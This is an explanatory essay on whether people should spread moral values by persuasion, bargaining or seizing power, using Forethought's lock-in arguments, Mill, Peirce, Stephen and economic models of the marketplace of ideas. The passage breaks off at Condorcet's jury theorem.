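# Persuasion and open deliberation as a way to spread values one believes correct

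## Three ways to spread values: persuasion, bargaining and seizure

Spreading values by persuasion means winning people over to a moral view through argument and open discussion. The alternatives are to bargain with people who keep their own views, or to seize power and force them to comply. Religious missionaries, opponents of the slave trade and campaigners for animals have all relied on persuasion to some degree. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether true views have any advantage when people argue freely. More recently, people who study the long-term future have taken up the subject because they think decisions in the coming century may permanently settle which values govern society.

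Suppose a few hundred people believe that most of humanity is badly wrong about animals. Humans slaughter some 200 million chickens a day, as the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse note in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. If chickens feel pain and fear, as they seem to, that looks like a moral catastrophe. Much of the progress that societies have made against discrimination and cruelty came from victims campaigning for themselves. Chickens cannot organise, so any change has to come from humans, most of whom currently see little wrong.

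### What the group could do

The group could try persuasion, which here means changing what people believe or value by giving them reasons they can examine and reject. It might publish evidence about pain in birds and argue that suffering matters in any species. A reader who finds the argument weak can reject it and keep eating chicken. Manipulation removes that freedom by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement.

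Persuasion can run in only one direction, as when a pamphleteer has no intention of learning from his readers. Deliberation is joint discussion in which every party, including the advocate, may change its mind. Suppose a campaigner recommends an outdoor system for hens, and a farmer replies that it would leave them worse off than their current barns. If she only wants to persuade, she will treat this as an objection to overcome. If she is deliberating, she has to accept that the farmer may be right, and change her demands if so.

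Bargaining leaves everyone's values unchanged. The two sides settle by exchanging concessions, and neither has to admit to a mistake. To use an example from Forethought, the group could pay a retailer to discount alternatives to animal products, even if the retailer never comes to care about chickens.

Seizure means gaining enough power to impose one's values without the consent of those who disagree. A coup is a clear example. A ban on factory farms passed by an elected majority is harder to classify. Its advocates would have won the majority's support through persuasion or bargaining, but the law would then compel a minority who still oppose it. Because that minority had a vote and can campaign for repeal, democratic law is closer to persuasion and bargaining than to seizure, even though it relies on force.

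Ashoka, the third Mauryan emperor, tried both force and argument on the same question. He ruled parts of present-day India, Pakistan and Afghanistan from about 268 to 232 BCE, according to EBSCO's *The Edicts of King Ashoka*. Twenty-six years after his coronation, he declared a long list of animals protected, including parrots, bats, queen ants and porcupines. He also sent officials out to teach and explain his moral code, the Dhamma. In an inscription from 242 BCE, translated in Access to Insight's *The Edicts of King Asoka*, he wrote that "Dhamma regulation is of little effect, while persuasion has much more effect," especially in getting people to stop harming and killing living beings.

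Ashoka's claim that persuasion worked better than rules is weak evidence, though it is a surprising thing for an emperor to put on a pillar. He was judging his own programme and gave no figures. His teachers were officers of the state, so villagers may not have felt free to disagree with them. The rules may also have failed because they could not be enforced. Scroll.in's *Emperor Ashoka's edicts prove that he valued secularism and non-violence* treats his more sweeping prohibitions as impossible to implement, and their failure is little guide to how enforceable ones would have worked.

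### What "correct" means

All this assumes that the group could be correct about animals, and philosophers disagree about what that would mean. Moral realists hold that there are facts about value that are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If a hen's suffering matters in this sense, a society that unanimously denied it would be wrong. Antirealists think there are no such facts. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays he wrote partly with Moorhouse, suggests that antirealists can take the correct moral view to mean "the preferences I'd have given some ideal reflective process".

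If there are moral truths, correct values are the true ones. If there are none, they are the values a person would endorse after ideal reflection, which means roughly that she knows the relevant facts, has resolved her own inconsistencies and has had as much time to think as she needs.

The translation lets realists and antirealists follow the same argument, but it changes what an advocate is doing. For the realist, the same values are correct for everyone. For the antirealist, which values are correct depends on the person, so the campaigner and the farmer might both reflect ideally, without error, and still reach different values. An argument could then draw the farmer towards the campaigner's reflective values and away from his own, which would be a loss by his own standards, however honest the argument was. An antirealist who wants to spread her values has to decide whether she minds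 this. A realist doesn't, but she does have to worry that her values are wrong.

A cruder antirealism holds that one outcome is morally better than another exactly when you prefer it. Someone who holds that view can't discover that her basic preferences are mistaken, so deliberation can only give her better information about how to satisfy them. Bringing in ideal reflection allows for moral error, without which it would be hard to say what a debate about values was for.

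An advocate may also care about her cause in two ways. She wants to do good *de re* if she wants a particular thing that she takes to be good, such as the end of chicken farming, and would still want it if she learned that something else was better. Someone who wants to do good *de dicto* wants whatever is in fact best and would switch, so she has a motive to find out whether she is right. Forethought doubts that many people today are like this. It thinks most people like a number of things, including their own power, and simply want more of them. If that is right, an advocate with an excellent argument about what is best may find that her audience isn't interested in that question.

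### Why small moral errors could cost a great deal

The choice between the strategies has become pressing for people who think about the long-term future because of a claim that MacAskill and Moorhouse call "no easy eutopia". They argue that only a narrow range of possible futures achieves most of the value humanity could achieve, and that even futures that would look magnificent to us can fall far short.

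Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* defines a "mostly-great" future as one with at least half the value of a "best feasible" future, which is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90 per cent of that value. A future is worth less than half as much as eutopia if an even chance of eutopia or extinction would be better than having that future for certain. The claim therefore implies that we should hope for a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction rather than be guaranteed any one of many futures that seem truly wonderful. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that this is not intuitively obvious, and add that hoping for such a gamble is different from being entitled to take it on other people's behalf.

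Their case starts with present-day moral disagreements. A cosmopolitan sees a world that allows millions of children to die every year from easily preventable diseases. Most religions hold that the majority of people follow the wrong faith or none. An opponent of abortion objects to over 70 million abortions a year, and a socialist sees extreme inequality nearly everywhere. These views cannot all be correct, but if almost any one of them is, society is going badly wrong and most of its members don't notice. Past societies kept slaves and subjugated women, and most of their members similarly failed to notice that this was wrong.

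They then imagine a society without the obvious faults, which they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live wonderfully happy and free lives, war has ended, nature has recovered and hardly any animals suffer. Our campaigners would have won. Yet this society might treat digital minds as property, even though those minds have moral standing and far outnumber humans. It might stay small when a much larger population would have been much better, or spend its resources on pleasure when knowledge and friendship mattered more. These errors could go without complaint because they need not make anyone in the society unhappy.

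To show how one error could do so much damage, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of a future may behave like a product of several factors instead of a sum. If a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors that each range from 0 to 1, the average is 0.78, but the product is only about 0.02 because of the single 0.03. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a future's expected value is about 0.03, while a future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. If 0.48 is treated as the best feasible score, a mostly-great future needs half that, 0.24, and the chance of five random factors reaching it is roughly 1.5 per cent.

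The toy model's result depends on multiplying the goods together. If they are added instead, the future with one terrible score keeps 78 per cent of its possible value, and the campaigners have less reason to worry. Someone who cares mainly that people can live as they choose may also think a great many futures would be nearly as good as the best. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue, however, that most plausible moral views turn out to be "fussy" when spelled out. If value grows in proportion to the resources that go into it, for example, a mostly-great future has to put almost all available resources to some very specific use. But they consider only views that can rank any two futures against each other, which they acknowledge is a very substantive assumption. The narrow target is a serious possibility, but nobody has shown more than that. Missing it would not have to be grim either, since a future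 worth a tiny fraction of the best could still be vastly better than the world today, as a post in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out.

If the target is narrow, though, the stakes are very large. As an illustration, MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century and that, if it does, the future will be 10 per cent as good as it could be. Removing every risk to survival would then gain 2 per cent of the best feasible value, while making the surviving future as good as possible would gain 72 per cent.

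### Does debate favour correct views, and soon enough?

Forethought's essay uses mostly arithmetic to answer the argument that, if the target is so narrow that the futures other people would choose waste most of what was possible, an advocate should get as much power as she can. In a world where different minds would never agree on values however long they reflected, someone with a billionth of the world's power might multiply her share a hundredfold through a very successful career of power-seeking. That would raise the future from a hundred-millionth to a millionth of the value it would have with her in sole charge. In a world where many minds would come to agree, the future is worth far more to begin with, and MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that a lifetime of ordinary work on improving it would achieve more than one part in a million. They exempt anyone who could multiply their power enormously,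 so the argument offers little reassurance about the people whose ambitions are most worrying.

They conclude that widespread agreement on correct values, with the motivation to act on them, is unlikely even under good conditions. They think it more likely that a minority reaches correct values and gets most of what it wants by trading with everyone else, provided that threats and concentrated power do not ruin the bargain. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, given survival, at roughly 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be.

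Persuasion still matters on this view, because there must be a minority who hold the correct values. MacAskill and Moorhouse count a group as small as one person in a million, weighted by power, as large enough to matter. Whether arguing is a good way to enlarge that group depends on whether open debate favours correct views. Force does not seem to favour them, since MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why people with correct moral views would be more likely to win a contest of force. Debate could favour them if the arguments for correct values are better and people can tell. If people cannot tell, those campaigning for correct values have no better prospects than a rival movement with catchier slogans, and more debate will only spread the views that are easiest to spread, correct or not.

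Even if debate favours correct views, those views have to prevail before lock-in, a state in which the values that govern society are impossible or very difficult to change. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) names the development of artificial general intelligence as one moment when lock-in might happen, and recommends widespread moral reflection and discussion beforehand. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill wants society to structure its deliberations so that better arguments "win out over time", which is a reasonable hope if there is enough time. A deadline also makes bargaining and seizure more tempting. One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observed that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on any decision that locks in particular values. The commenter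 feared that people who set out to influence lock-in will be drawn towards drastic unilateral action.

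## Why free discussion helps even those who are right

In chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859), probably the best-known defence of free discussion, the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that silencing an opinion does harm whether the opinion is true, partly true or false. His argument applies even to an advocate who is certain of her values. She may see open debate only as a risk, because her opponents might win over people she could have convinced and she expects to learn nothing from them. Strossen and Lukianoff call Mill's argument "Mill's Trident" in *Does free speech ‘inevitably’ lead towards truth?*, an essay for the American free-speech group FIRE. A person can only be wrong, partly wrong or wholly right, and discussion is supposed to help in every case.

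Mill argued against coercion, whether by law or by social pressure. He thought employers who refuse to hire heretics silence them about as effectively as prison would. He wasn't comparing persuasion with other ways of spreading values, so his arguments need some adapting before they apply to that choice.

### When the critics may have a point

Mill first argues that the silenced opinion may be true. Anyone who suppresses it because she is sure it is false treats her certainty as a guarantee that she is right. Mill observes that nearly everyone admits to being fallible in general, but hardly anyone takes precautions against it. People rely on the agreement of those around them, even though the same accidents of upbringing that make a man an Anglican in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking.

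Mill's most uncomfortable example is Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher. Mill thought him a better Christian, in everything except doctrine, than almost any Christian ruler since. Yet Marcus authorised the persecution of Christians because he sincerely believed their religion would dissolve the ties that held society together.

If our advocate is right, the opinion she wants to silence is false, and silencing it would not deprive anyone of a truth. But she can't tell from her confidence alone that she is right, since Marcus Aurelius and many others were confident and wrong. The best evidence available to her is that her view has survived serious attempts to refute it. If she prevents those attempts, she may still be right, but she loses her grounds for thinking so.

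Mill thought it more common, though, for each side to hold part of the truth. Educated people in the eighteenth century greatly admired modern civilisation, and Rousseau attacked it. Mill judged the admirers closer to the truth but thought they still needed Rousseau, because he saw the worth of a simple life and the damage done by an artificial society. Similarly, the campaigner may be right that hens suffer while the farmer is right about their housing. This argument doesn't apply to an advocate who is right about everything, but very few people can reasonably think that they are.

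Suppose an advocate has ten value commitments, on matters such as animals, punishment, equality and future generations, and is 90 per cent sure of each. Suppose also that being wrong about one makes her no more likely to be wrong about another. Her chance of being right on all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. She has a 39 per cent chance of making exactly one mistake and a 26 per cent chance of making two or more. To be 90 per cent sure of the whole set, she would have to be about 99 per cent sure of each commitment.

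Real commitments tend to be linked. If all ten followed from one premise and were right only if it was, her chance of being right about everything would rise to 90 per cent, but if the premise were wrong, all ten would be wrong. Either way, she should expect one of the ten to be wrong on average. In Forethought's toy model, one serious error could be enough to lose most of a future's value.

So she has something to learn, but she won't necessarily learn it from debate. If each commitment is a yes-or-no question, and debate leads her to change half her wrong answers and 2 per cent of her right ones, her chance of being right rises from 90 to 93.2 per cent on any one question and from 35 to 49 per cent on all ten. But if she changed more than about 5.6 per cent of her right answers, debate would leave her worse off. She has nine times as many right answers as wrong ones, so she gains only if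 she is more than nine times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one. For someone who is right 99 per cent of the time, the ratio has to exceed 99. Mill's case is therefore weakest where the advocate is already very reliable and easily swayed by a clever speaker.

### When the critics are wrong

Mill made two further arguments that assume the accepted opinion is the whole truth, so they apply fully to an advocate who is right.

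John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people who have never heard a true opinion contested hold it as a prejudice. "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that," he wrote. He made an exception for mathematics, where students can understand a theorem without meeting anyone who denies it, because there is nothing to be said for the wrong side. But in morals and politics, he thought, three-quarters of the case for any disputed view consists in explaining away whatever seems to favour its rivals, so a person who doesn't know the rival views doesn't know most of the case for her own. She also has to hear those views from people who believe them and will defend them as well as they can, not just from a teacher who rejects them.

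Advocates also have a practical reason to let their converts hear objections. Nobody can shut out discussion completely, and Mill expected beliefs held without grounds to collapse at the first semblance of an argument. A movement that protects its converts from objections may therefore lose them to the first competent objector they meet.

In *Free Speech and Justified True Belief* (2019), the legal scholar Joseph Blocher bases a theory of free speech on a similar idea. American lawyers have usually defended free speech as a way to reach the truth. Blocher suggests that the aim should be knowledge, which he defines roughly as true belief with proper justification. A prosecutor who lies to convict a guilty defendant gives the jury a true belief, but the jury doesn't know that the defendant is guilty, and a court might overturn the conviction. Much like that prosecutor, an advocate who spreads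 correct values by trickery would give people correct beliefs but not knowledge.

Mill's remaining argument is that without opposition, people lose sight of what a belief means as well as the reasons for it. His example is the Christianity of his own day. Believers said that the poor are blessed and that they should give their coat to anyone who takes their cloak, and he thought they were sincere. Yet he guessed that not one in a thousand judged their own conduct by these rules, and that most followed the custom of their class or nation instead. The early Christians, who had to defend their creed against a hostile world, lived by it. If Mill is right, an advocate could persuade everyone that animal suffering matters and find, two generations later, that people still agree but do nothing about it.

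Mill's evidence is thin. He gave no source for his figure of one in a thousand, and the contrast between early and Victorian Christians could have another explanation. Joining a small, persecuted sect takes unusual commitment, whereas most Victorian Christians were born into the faith. The early Christians might have been just as devout if nobody had ever argued with them. Mill did notice that later believers had inherited their creed, but he treated this as part of the same decline and didn't try to separate its effect from that of the lack of debate.

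Mill thought that agreement on a truth was worth having, even though losing one's opponents is a real drawback. He said that human well-being could almost be measured by the number of important truths that people no longer dispute. Once a truth was settled, he wanted teachers to find a substitute for debate with real opponents. Socrates had done this by cross-examining people who had only absorbed received opinion, and medieval universities had done it by making students argue both sides. If no opponents exist, Mill wanted people to invent them and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could find.

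### What Mill did not claim

Mill thought advocates with correct values could still lose, though people often credit him with believing that truth is bound to win. He called the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution a "pleasant falsehood". By his count, reformers had started the Reformation at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities had put it down every time. He thought persecution worked unless the heretics were too numerous to persecute effectively, and that Christianity survived in the Roman Empire because the persecutions were short, with long gaps between them.

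Mill did claim that truth has one advantage, which is that people can rediscover it. Rulers may stamp out a true opinion several times, but over the ages people will generally keep finding it again until it gathers enough support to survive. Mill did not explain why false opinions shouldn't also come back. Presumably he thought that people keep encountering evidence for true ones, which is plausible for astronomy and harder to show for ethics. Rediscovery also depends on later generations being free enough to act on what they find, and it is too slow to offer much reassurance to anyone who expects lock-in within decades.

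Mill didn't expect debate to convert the debaters. He admitted that free discussion often makes sectarians worse, because they reject a truth more violently when it comes from an enemy. He thought the benefit went to calmer bystanders who hear both sides. An advocate who judges a debate by whether her opponent gives in therefore overlooks the people it is most likely to help. Strossen and Lukianoff likewise call free speech necessary but not sufficient for finding the truth, and deny that its serious defenders ever promised more. It is a separate question whether truth has any advantage in open competition, as Milton hoped and as Justice Holmes's market metaphor suggests.

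In the introductory chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill also restricted his principle of liberty to people capable of improving through free and equal discussion. This excluded children and whole societies he considered backward, for which he was willing to accept despotism if it improved them. The condition makes sense, since discussion can't correct people who are unable to take part in it. But it gives an ambitious advocate an easy excuse, because she only has to decide that those who disagree with her are past improving, as Marcus Aurelius could have decided about the Christians.

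### Peirce on stubbornness and authority

Mill was mostly concerned with whether people are entitled to their beliefs. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), asked which ways of settling beliefs actually keep them settled. He described doubt as an irritation that people struggle to escape, and he thought a firm belief satisfies them whether it is true or false. Someone could therefore try to escape doubt by picking an answer and refusing to hear anything against it, which Peirce called the method of tenacity. A friend had once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper, in case its fallacies changed his mind about free trade.

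Peirce objected that tenacity fails in practice. Unless the stubborn man becomes a hermit, he will meet people who think differently, and in some saner moment it will occur to him that their opinions may be as good as his own. The problem then becomes how to settle beliefs for the whole community.

A state can try to spread its beliefs by authority, teaching approved doctrines to the young, keeping people ignorant of alternatives, and terrifying or killing those who dissent. Peirce thought this far more successful than individuals stubbornly clinging to their own beliefs, but no state can regulate opinion on every subject. Some people will learn that other countries and other ages have believed quite different things, and realize that they hold their own beliefs only because of where they happened to grow up. Once they can find no reason to rank their own nation's views above those of others,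 they begin to doubt.

People who hold correct values only because the state taught them can start to doubt those values when they meet foreigners who disagree. They are as vulnerable to this as people who were taught incorrect values, since neither group can say why the foreigners are mistaken. An advocate who imposes her values by authority therefore leaves them open to doubts that she could have guarded against by giving people reasons.

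The weakness may take a long time to show. Peirce compared the lifespan of some organised faiths to geological epochs, and predicted that authority would always govern the mass of mankind. The doubters he described were a few unusually thoughtful people who needed others to compare themselves with, and a government that controlled the whole world and its history books might leave them no one. His argument gives a reason to expect imposed values to be brittle in a diverse world, but much less reason to expect this in a uniform one.

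Peirce also had doubts about discussion. He thought that if people just talk until they settle on whatever seems agreeable to reason, their opinions will develop as taste does, and taste follows fashion. Metaphysicians had worked this way for centuries without reaching a fixed agreement. His moral example was a European who concludes from his conscience alone that polygamy is licentious, then discovers that Hindus reject Christianity because they consider the European treatment of women immoral. Peirce's remedy was science, in which something independent of human opinion pushes everyone towards the same conclusion. A moral realist can hope that moral facts do this too, but she has to explain how they affect anybody's beliefs. Without that explanation, debate about values looks worryingly similar to the debates among metaphysicians.

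### Stephen's objection

James Fitzjames Stephen, an English lawyer who later became a judge, made the most direct attack on Mill's argument from fallibility. In *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873), he replied that one can suppress an opinion without claiming to be infallible. Mill had anticipated this objection and stated it well. Governments have levied bad taxes and fought unjust wars, yet nobody concludes that they should never tax or fight. They act on their best judgement, knowing that it may be mistaken, and the objection holds that they may suppress a dangerous doctrine on the same basis.

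Stephen did not want censorship everywhere. Stuart Warner's foreword to the book, published by Liberty Fund as *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty* (1993), presents him as valuing liberty for its results and distrusting any simple rule about it. He wanted to weigh "the advantages and disadvantages of compulsion and liberty respectively in particular cases". In his *Review of Fitzjames Stephen, Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873), the philosopher Henry Sidgwick was unimpressed by most of the book but granted that Stephen had found the right arguments against Mill, who seemed to have forgotten that a utilitarian can't lay down absolute practical rules.

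Mill's best answer is that suppressing an opinion differs from other fallible acts because it removes the means of correcting a mistake. Critics of a bad tax can point to the damage and campaign for repeal, but if the government bans their criticism, the mistake may last indefinitely. Mill distinguished between presuming an opinion is true because nobody has refuted it, despite every opportunity, and assuming it is true in order to prevent anyone from refuting it. A person can feel certain without assuming infallibility in his sense. She assumes it when she decides the question for other people without letting them hear the other side.

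According to a post in an online class discussion titled *soy-Milquetoast*, the philosopher David Lewis pressed a version of the objection in which a person holds the debate first and closes it afterwards. After hearing enough on both sides, she may be rationally sure that she is right. Mill allows her to act on that assurance, and she might do so by censoring those who still disagree.

Confidence in a belief is only as good as the objections people have thought of so far. Mill remarked in 1859 that even Newton's physics would deserve less confidence if nobody were permitted to question it. A censor who ended debate about Newton's physics that year could have pointed to nearly two centuries of successful tests, but within sixty years Einstein had replaced Newton's theory of gravity.

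Stephen seems to me to be right about the word "infallibility", since a censor can consistently say that she might be wrong but that the opinion is dangerous enough to justify the risk. Mill's argument still has defenders, including Alexander Brown (2010) in *On behalf of J. S. Mill's 'Assumption of Infallibility' Argument*. But an advocate should care more about Mill's point about correction, which holds even if he chose the wrong word. It doesn't prove that suppression is never justified, but it does show that an advocate who suppresses opposing views loses her best means of finding out that she was mistaken, and that she will be a poor judge of how much she has lost.

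### From hearing critics to relying on persuasion

An advocate could accept nearly all of this and still plan to seize power. She might invite the best critics to a private seminar, listen for a year, revise her values and then impose them. Mill saw something similar in the Catholic Church, which let trusted clergy read heretical books in order to answer them, while ordinary believers needed special permission. Neither group could choose what to believe. The clergy became skilful debaters, but Mill didn't think this freed their minds.

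Mill preferred public debate to the seminar with good reason, because nobody can know that an answer is satisfactory unless the objectors have a chance to say that it isn't, and guests who depend on their host's goodwill may not say so. But a more careful ruler could avoid this problem by letting her critics publish freely, so long as everyone obeyed her laws. Mill's case against silencing people doesn't apply to her, and she can listen to objections without acting on them. His wider principle, that coercion is justified only to prevent harm to others, might restrain her, but an advocate who wants to abolish chicken farming will say that she is preventing harm.

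If someone spreads her values by force, people may obey without understanding those values, and drop them when they can. Persuasion may only postpone this problem, because the people she persuades will know the arguments, but their children will mostly inherit the conclusion, as Mill's Victorian Christians had. She needs a further reason to prefer persuasion, either that arguing moves people towards correct values more often than away from them, or that she has no right to impose her values even if they are correct.

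## Whether competition among ideas favours true ones

Many defenders of free speech think that true views tend to win more converts than false ones when they compete openly. American lawyers call this competition the marketplace of ideas. People put forward rival claims, listeners compare them, and the claims with better support gain believers while the rest lose them. Nobody has to know in advance which claims are true. The better claim doesn't need a large advantage in any one comparison, because many people will compare the claims over many years.

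A true claim can lose to a rival because listeners never hear it, cannot tell that it has better support, or can tell and still prefer the rival. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) treats the power of true replies to false speech as depending on whether the replies reach listeners and whether listeners believe them.

### From Milton to Holmes

*Areopagitica* (1644), by the poet John Milton, is the most famous early statement of the idea that truth wins in open debate. The pamphlet attacked a law Parliament had passed the year before, which required printers to obtain a licence. Milton asked, "Who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?" He thought only God was stronger than truth, and his confidence was partly religious. A reader who doesn't expect God to help truth needs another reason to think it will prevail.

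Milton also admitted that truth at first looks less plausible than many errors to people influenced by prejudice and custom. He meant this as a warning that licensers would ban truths by mistake, but ordinary readers have the same prejudices and may reject the same truths. He also excluded some views from the contest. He would not tolerate Catholicism or anything "impious or evil absolutely" against faith or morals, and Brietzke (1997), in *How and Why the Marketplace of Ideas Fails*, points out that Milton accepted the burning of a published book if it proved a "monster". A moral reformer whose views Parliament considered wicked could therefore not have relied on Milton's argument for protection.

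The market metaphor for ideas entered American law in 1919, when the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of Russian immigrants who had circulated leaflets against American intervention in Russia. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented. In a passage reprinted in the University of Baltimore's *Abrams v. United States*, he conceded that persecution is "perfectly logical", since people who are sure of their premises and their power, and who want a result with all their heart, will naturally write their wishes into law. But time has upset many beliefs that people once fought for, and Holmes thought anyone who realised this would come to see a thought's power to win acceptance in the market as "the best test of truth".

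The best available test of truth may still be a poor one. An eyewitness, for example, may be the best evidence of who robbed a bank and be wrong a third of the time. Holmes called the American constitution an experiment, based on imperfect knowledge, and he didn't promise that truth would win. Six years later, in a dissent that Blocher quotes, he wrote that if a belief in proletarian dictatorship was destined to prevail, free speech meant letting it have its way. Holmes gives an advocate a reason to distrust her own certainty, but he doesn't suggest that she will succeed.

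Coase (1974) quotes the economist Aaron Director's observation that people urged a free market in intellectual life long before they urged one in goods. The case for open debate may therefore survive even if the comparison with markets is a bad one.

### What markets supply

In *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman and the economist James Cox (1996) took the market comparison literally and examined the claim that people will hold more true beliefs if market forces alone regulate speech. They argued that this claim mistakes what competitive markets maximise. A perfectly competitive market is efficient, which means that nobody can become better off, in their own judgement, without someone else becoming worse off. It gives people what they want and can pay for. Sparrow and Goodin (2001), in *The competition of ideas*, conclude that even an ideal market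 will sort true ideas from false ones only among people who want nothing but truth. People who also want comfort or reassurance will get some mixture of these and truth.

Suppose two columnists write about chicken farming, and we score their work out of ten for accuracy and comfort. The careful columnist gets 8 for accuracy and 2 for comfort, while her rival gets 4 and 9. A reader who weighs the two qualities equally rates the careful columnist at 5 and the rival at 6.5. She would prefer the careful columnist only if accuracy counted for more than about 64 per cent of her judgement. Adding more columnists won't help the reader much if they have learned what their readers like.

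Readers who do want the truth may not recognise it. Someone who buys a bad used car finds out when it breaks down, but Goldman and Cox note that people who buy information often can't tell whether it is true even after they have it. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that when buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they won't pay a good car's price, so its owner keeps it off the market. Careful reporting costs more than making stories up, so it too may disappear if readers can't tell the difference and won't pay more for it. Goldman and Cox also cite evidence that even in physics journals, published corrections do little to stop the original error from spreading.

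Sparrow and Goodin observe that a politician or preacher who gains power from the number of his followers will be tempted to smear opponents, or to bribe and intimidate, tactics that don't require his ideas to be true. They add that sharing your neighbours' ideas makes it easier to deal with them, so a belief becomes more useful to hold as it spreads. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) argues that an idea's success on social media often depends less on its quality than on its ability to capture attention.

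True ideas may still have an advantage. People badly want to know some truths, such as whether their brakes work, because they suffer if they are wrong. But moral mistakes often harm someone other than the person who makes them, so moral advocates can rely less on this motive. A shopper who is wrong about how chickens should be treated, for example, doesn't suffer for it herself.

### Is there a better version of the argument?

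Joo (2014), in *The Worst Test of Truth*, argues that the marketplace metaphor misdescribes markets as well as speech. Lawmakers assume that markets are particularly bad at identifying truth, which is why mail-fraud and securities laws regulate commercial information more strictly than other speech. Joo concludes that the metaphor is no guide to how to treat speech. But someone could keep the metaphor and conclude that a healthy market in ideas also needs rules against lying. Such rules would best suit factual claims that a court can decide, such as whether a farm's hens go outdoors. It would be alarming to let a court decide a moral question such as whether hens matter.

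Truth on the Market's *The Marketplace of Ideas* (2023) offers the most persuasive recent defence of open debate. It concedes that public debate often fails and doesn't promise that truth will win, but argues that a government with the power to impose "the truth" would do far more harm. Holmes said something similar, and there are good grounds for this view. Goldman and Cox note that a state may have its own interests in a dispute and may be incompetent to settle it. An advocate who plans to take over the press should worry that she will have the same two problems.

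Comparing unregulated debate only with the worst alternative, a government that dictates the truth, leaves out milder ones. American courts, for example, search for truth under rules that let a judge exclude relevant evidence if it is too likely to mislead the jury. Goldman and Cox compare free markets in speech with adversarial systems of this kind. Even if every alternative is worse, debate might still lead people away from correct values, only more slowly than a censor would.

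Some defenders of free speech no longer argue that it leads to truth. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) recounts the legal scholar C. Edwin Baker's argument that we should have no confidence in the marketplace of ideas to deliver the best truths, because people seek out and remember information that suits their existing beliefs. On this view, free speech is valuable because it respects the speaker's autonomy. Respect for autonomy may be a good reason to let an advocate speak, but it gives her no reason to expect that people will come to agree with her.

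### When rivals bring out the facts

Economists have worked out some of the conditions under which competition can reveal the truth. Suppose an inspector gives every egg farm a welfare score between 0 and 100, with the scores spread evenly. Farmers can publish their scores or hide them but can't change them. If nobody publishes, shoppers will assume that each farm scores about 50, so the farms above 50 gain by publishing. Shoppers can then work out that the remaining farms average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the very worst farms have nothing to gain from publishing. Goldman and Cox stress that it works only where people can verify information once they have it, and where someone can punish lies.

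The shoppers in this example learn everything without hearing from a critic, because they treat silence as bad news. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that competition may be unnecessary for listeners like these, who know what evidence could exist and what the speaker wants. They also found that competition is not generally enough to protect less sophisticated listeners, such as a shopper who has never heard of welfare scores and so won't notice that one is missing.

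Competition can be enough to bring out the truth if the competitors' interests are sufficiently opposed. Farmers will publish every checkable fact in favour of their barns, and campaigners every checkable fact against them, so the shopper only has to read both. Gentzkow and Kamenica state in general terms the condition that Milgrom and Roberts identified, which is that at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is. Even bitter opponents may both want to hide the same fact. If a third kind of housing is better for hens than both the barns and the outdoor system the campaigners prefer, neither side has any reason to mention it.

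In these models a speaker can hide evidence but can't fake it. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) allows lying, but with a penalty that grows with the size of the lie, as it might when a speaker risks her reputation or a lawsuit. The listener chooses between two actions, such as approving or rejecting a project. A single source who wants approval tells the truth when the facts are clearly good or clearly bad, and reports the same inflated figure for everything in between. A second source with the opposite bias makes it harder for the first to mislead the listener, but may also lie in the other direction.

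Sanesi and Vaccari find that a second source helps the listener if that source loses enough by lying. As this loss grows, the mistakes the second source causes disappear, but it still restrains the first source. However, a sufficiently sceptical listener can do better with one biased source than with two. The model also allows many outcomes, depending on how listeners interpret unexpected reports, and the result in favour of competition depends on a particular rule for choosing among those outcomes.

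When campaigners and farmers argue about how many hens break bones, the debate fits these models fairly well, because vets can count fractures and either side would be embarrassed if it had invented them. But counting can't settle how much a hen's broken leg matters compared with cheaper eggs, so both sides can exaggerate with little risk.

### Audiences that want to hear they are right

In *The Market for News* (2005), the economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer assumed that readers like to see their beliefs confirmed and that newspapers can slant stories to please them. If readers share a belief, competition lowers newspaper prices but does not improve accuracy, because every newspaper slants the same way. If readers disagree, newspapers target different groups and slant towards the extremes. Someone who read all the newspapers could piece together an unbiased account, so the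 economists concluded that differences among readers improve accuracy more than competition does. The model is theoretical and assumes readers' bias instead of measuring it.

On this account, advocates who challenge something nearly everyone believes have the worst prospects. Hardly any readers want to hear that their diet is a moral catastrophe, so no newspaper gains much by saying it. Rewarding people for seeming honest is not enough to ensure that they tell the truth. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) reports experimental work by Thaler (2025) in which an incentive to appear truthful could lead people to make false reports tailored to their audience's political beliefs.

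### A hundred and one voters

A crowd may be good at judging claims even if its members are not very good at it. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered a group of voters choosing between a right and a wrong answer, each independently more likely than not to be right. He proved that a majority is more reliable than a single voter, and that its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows.

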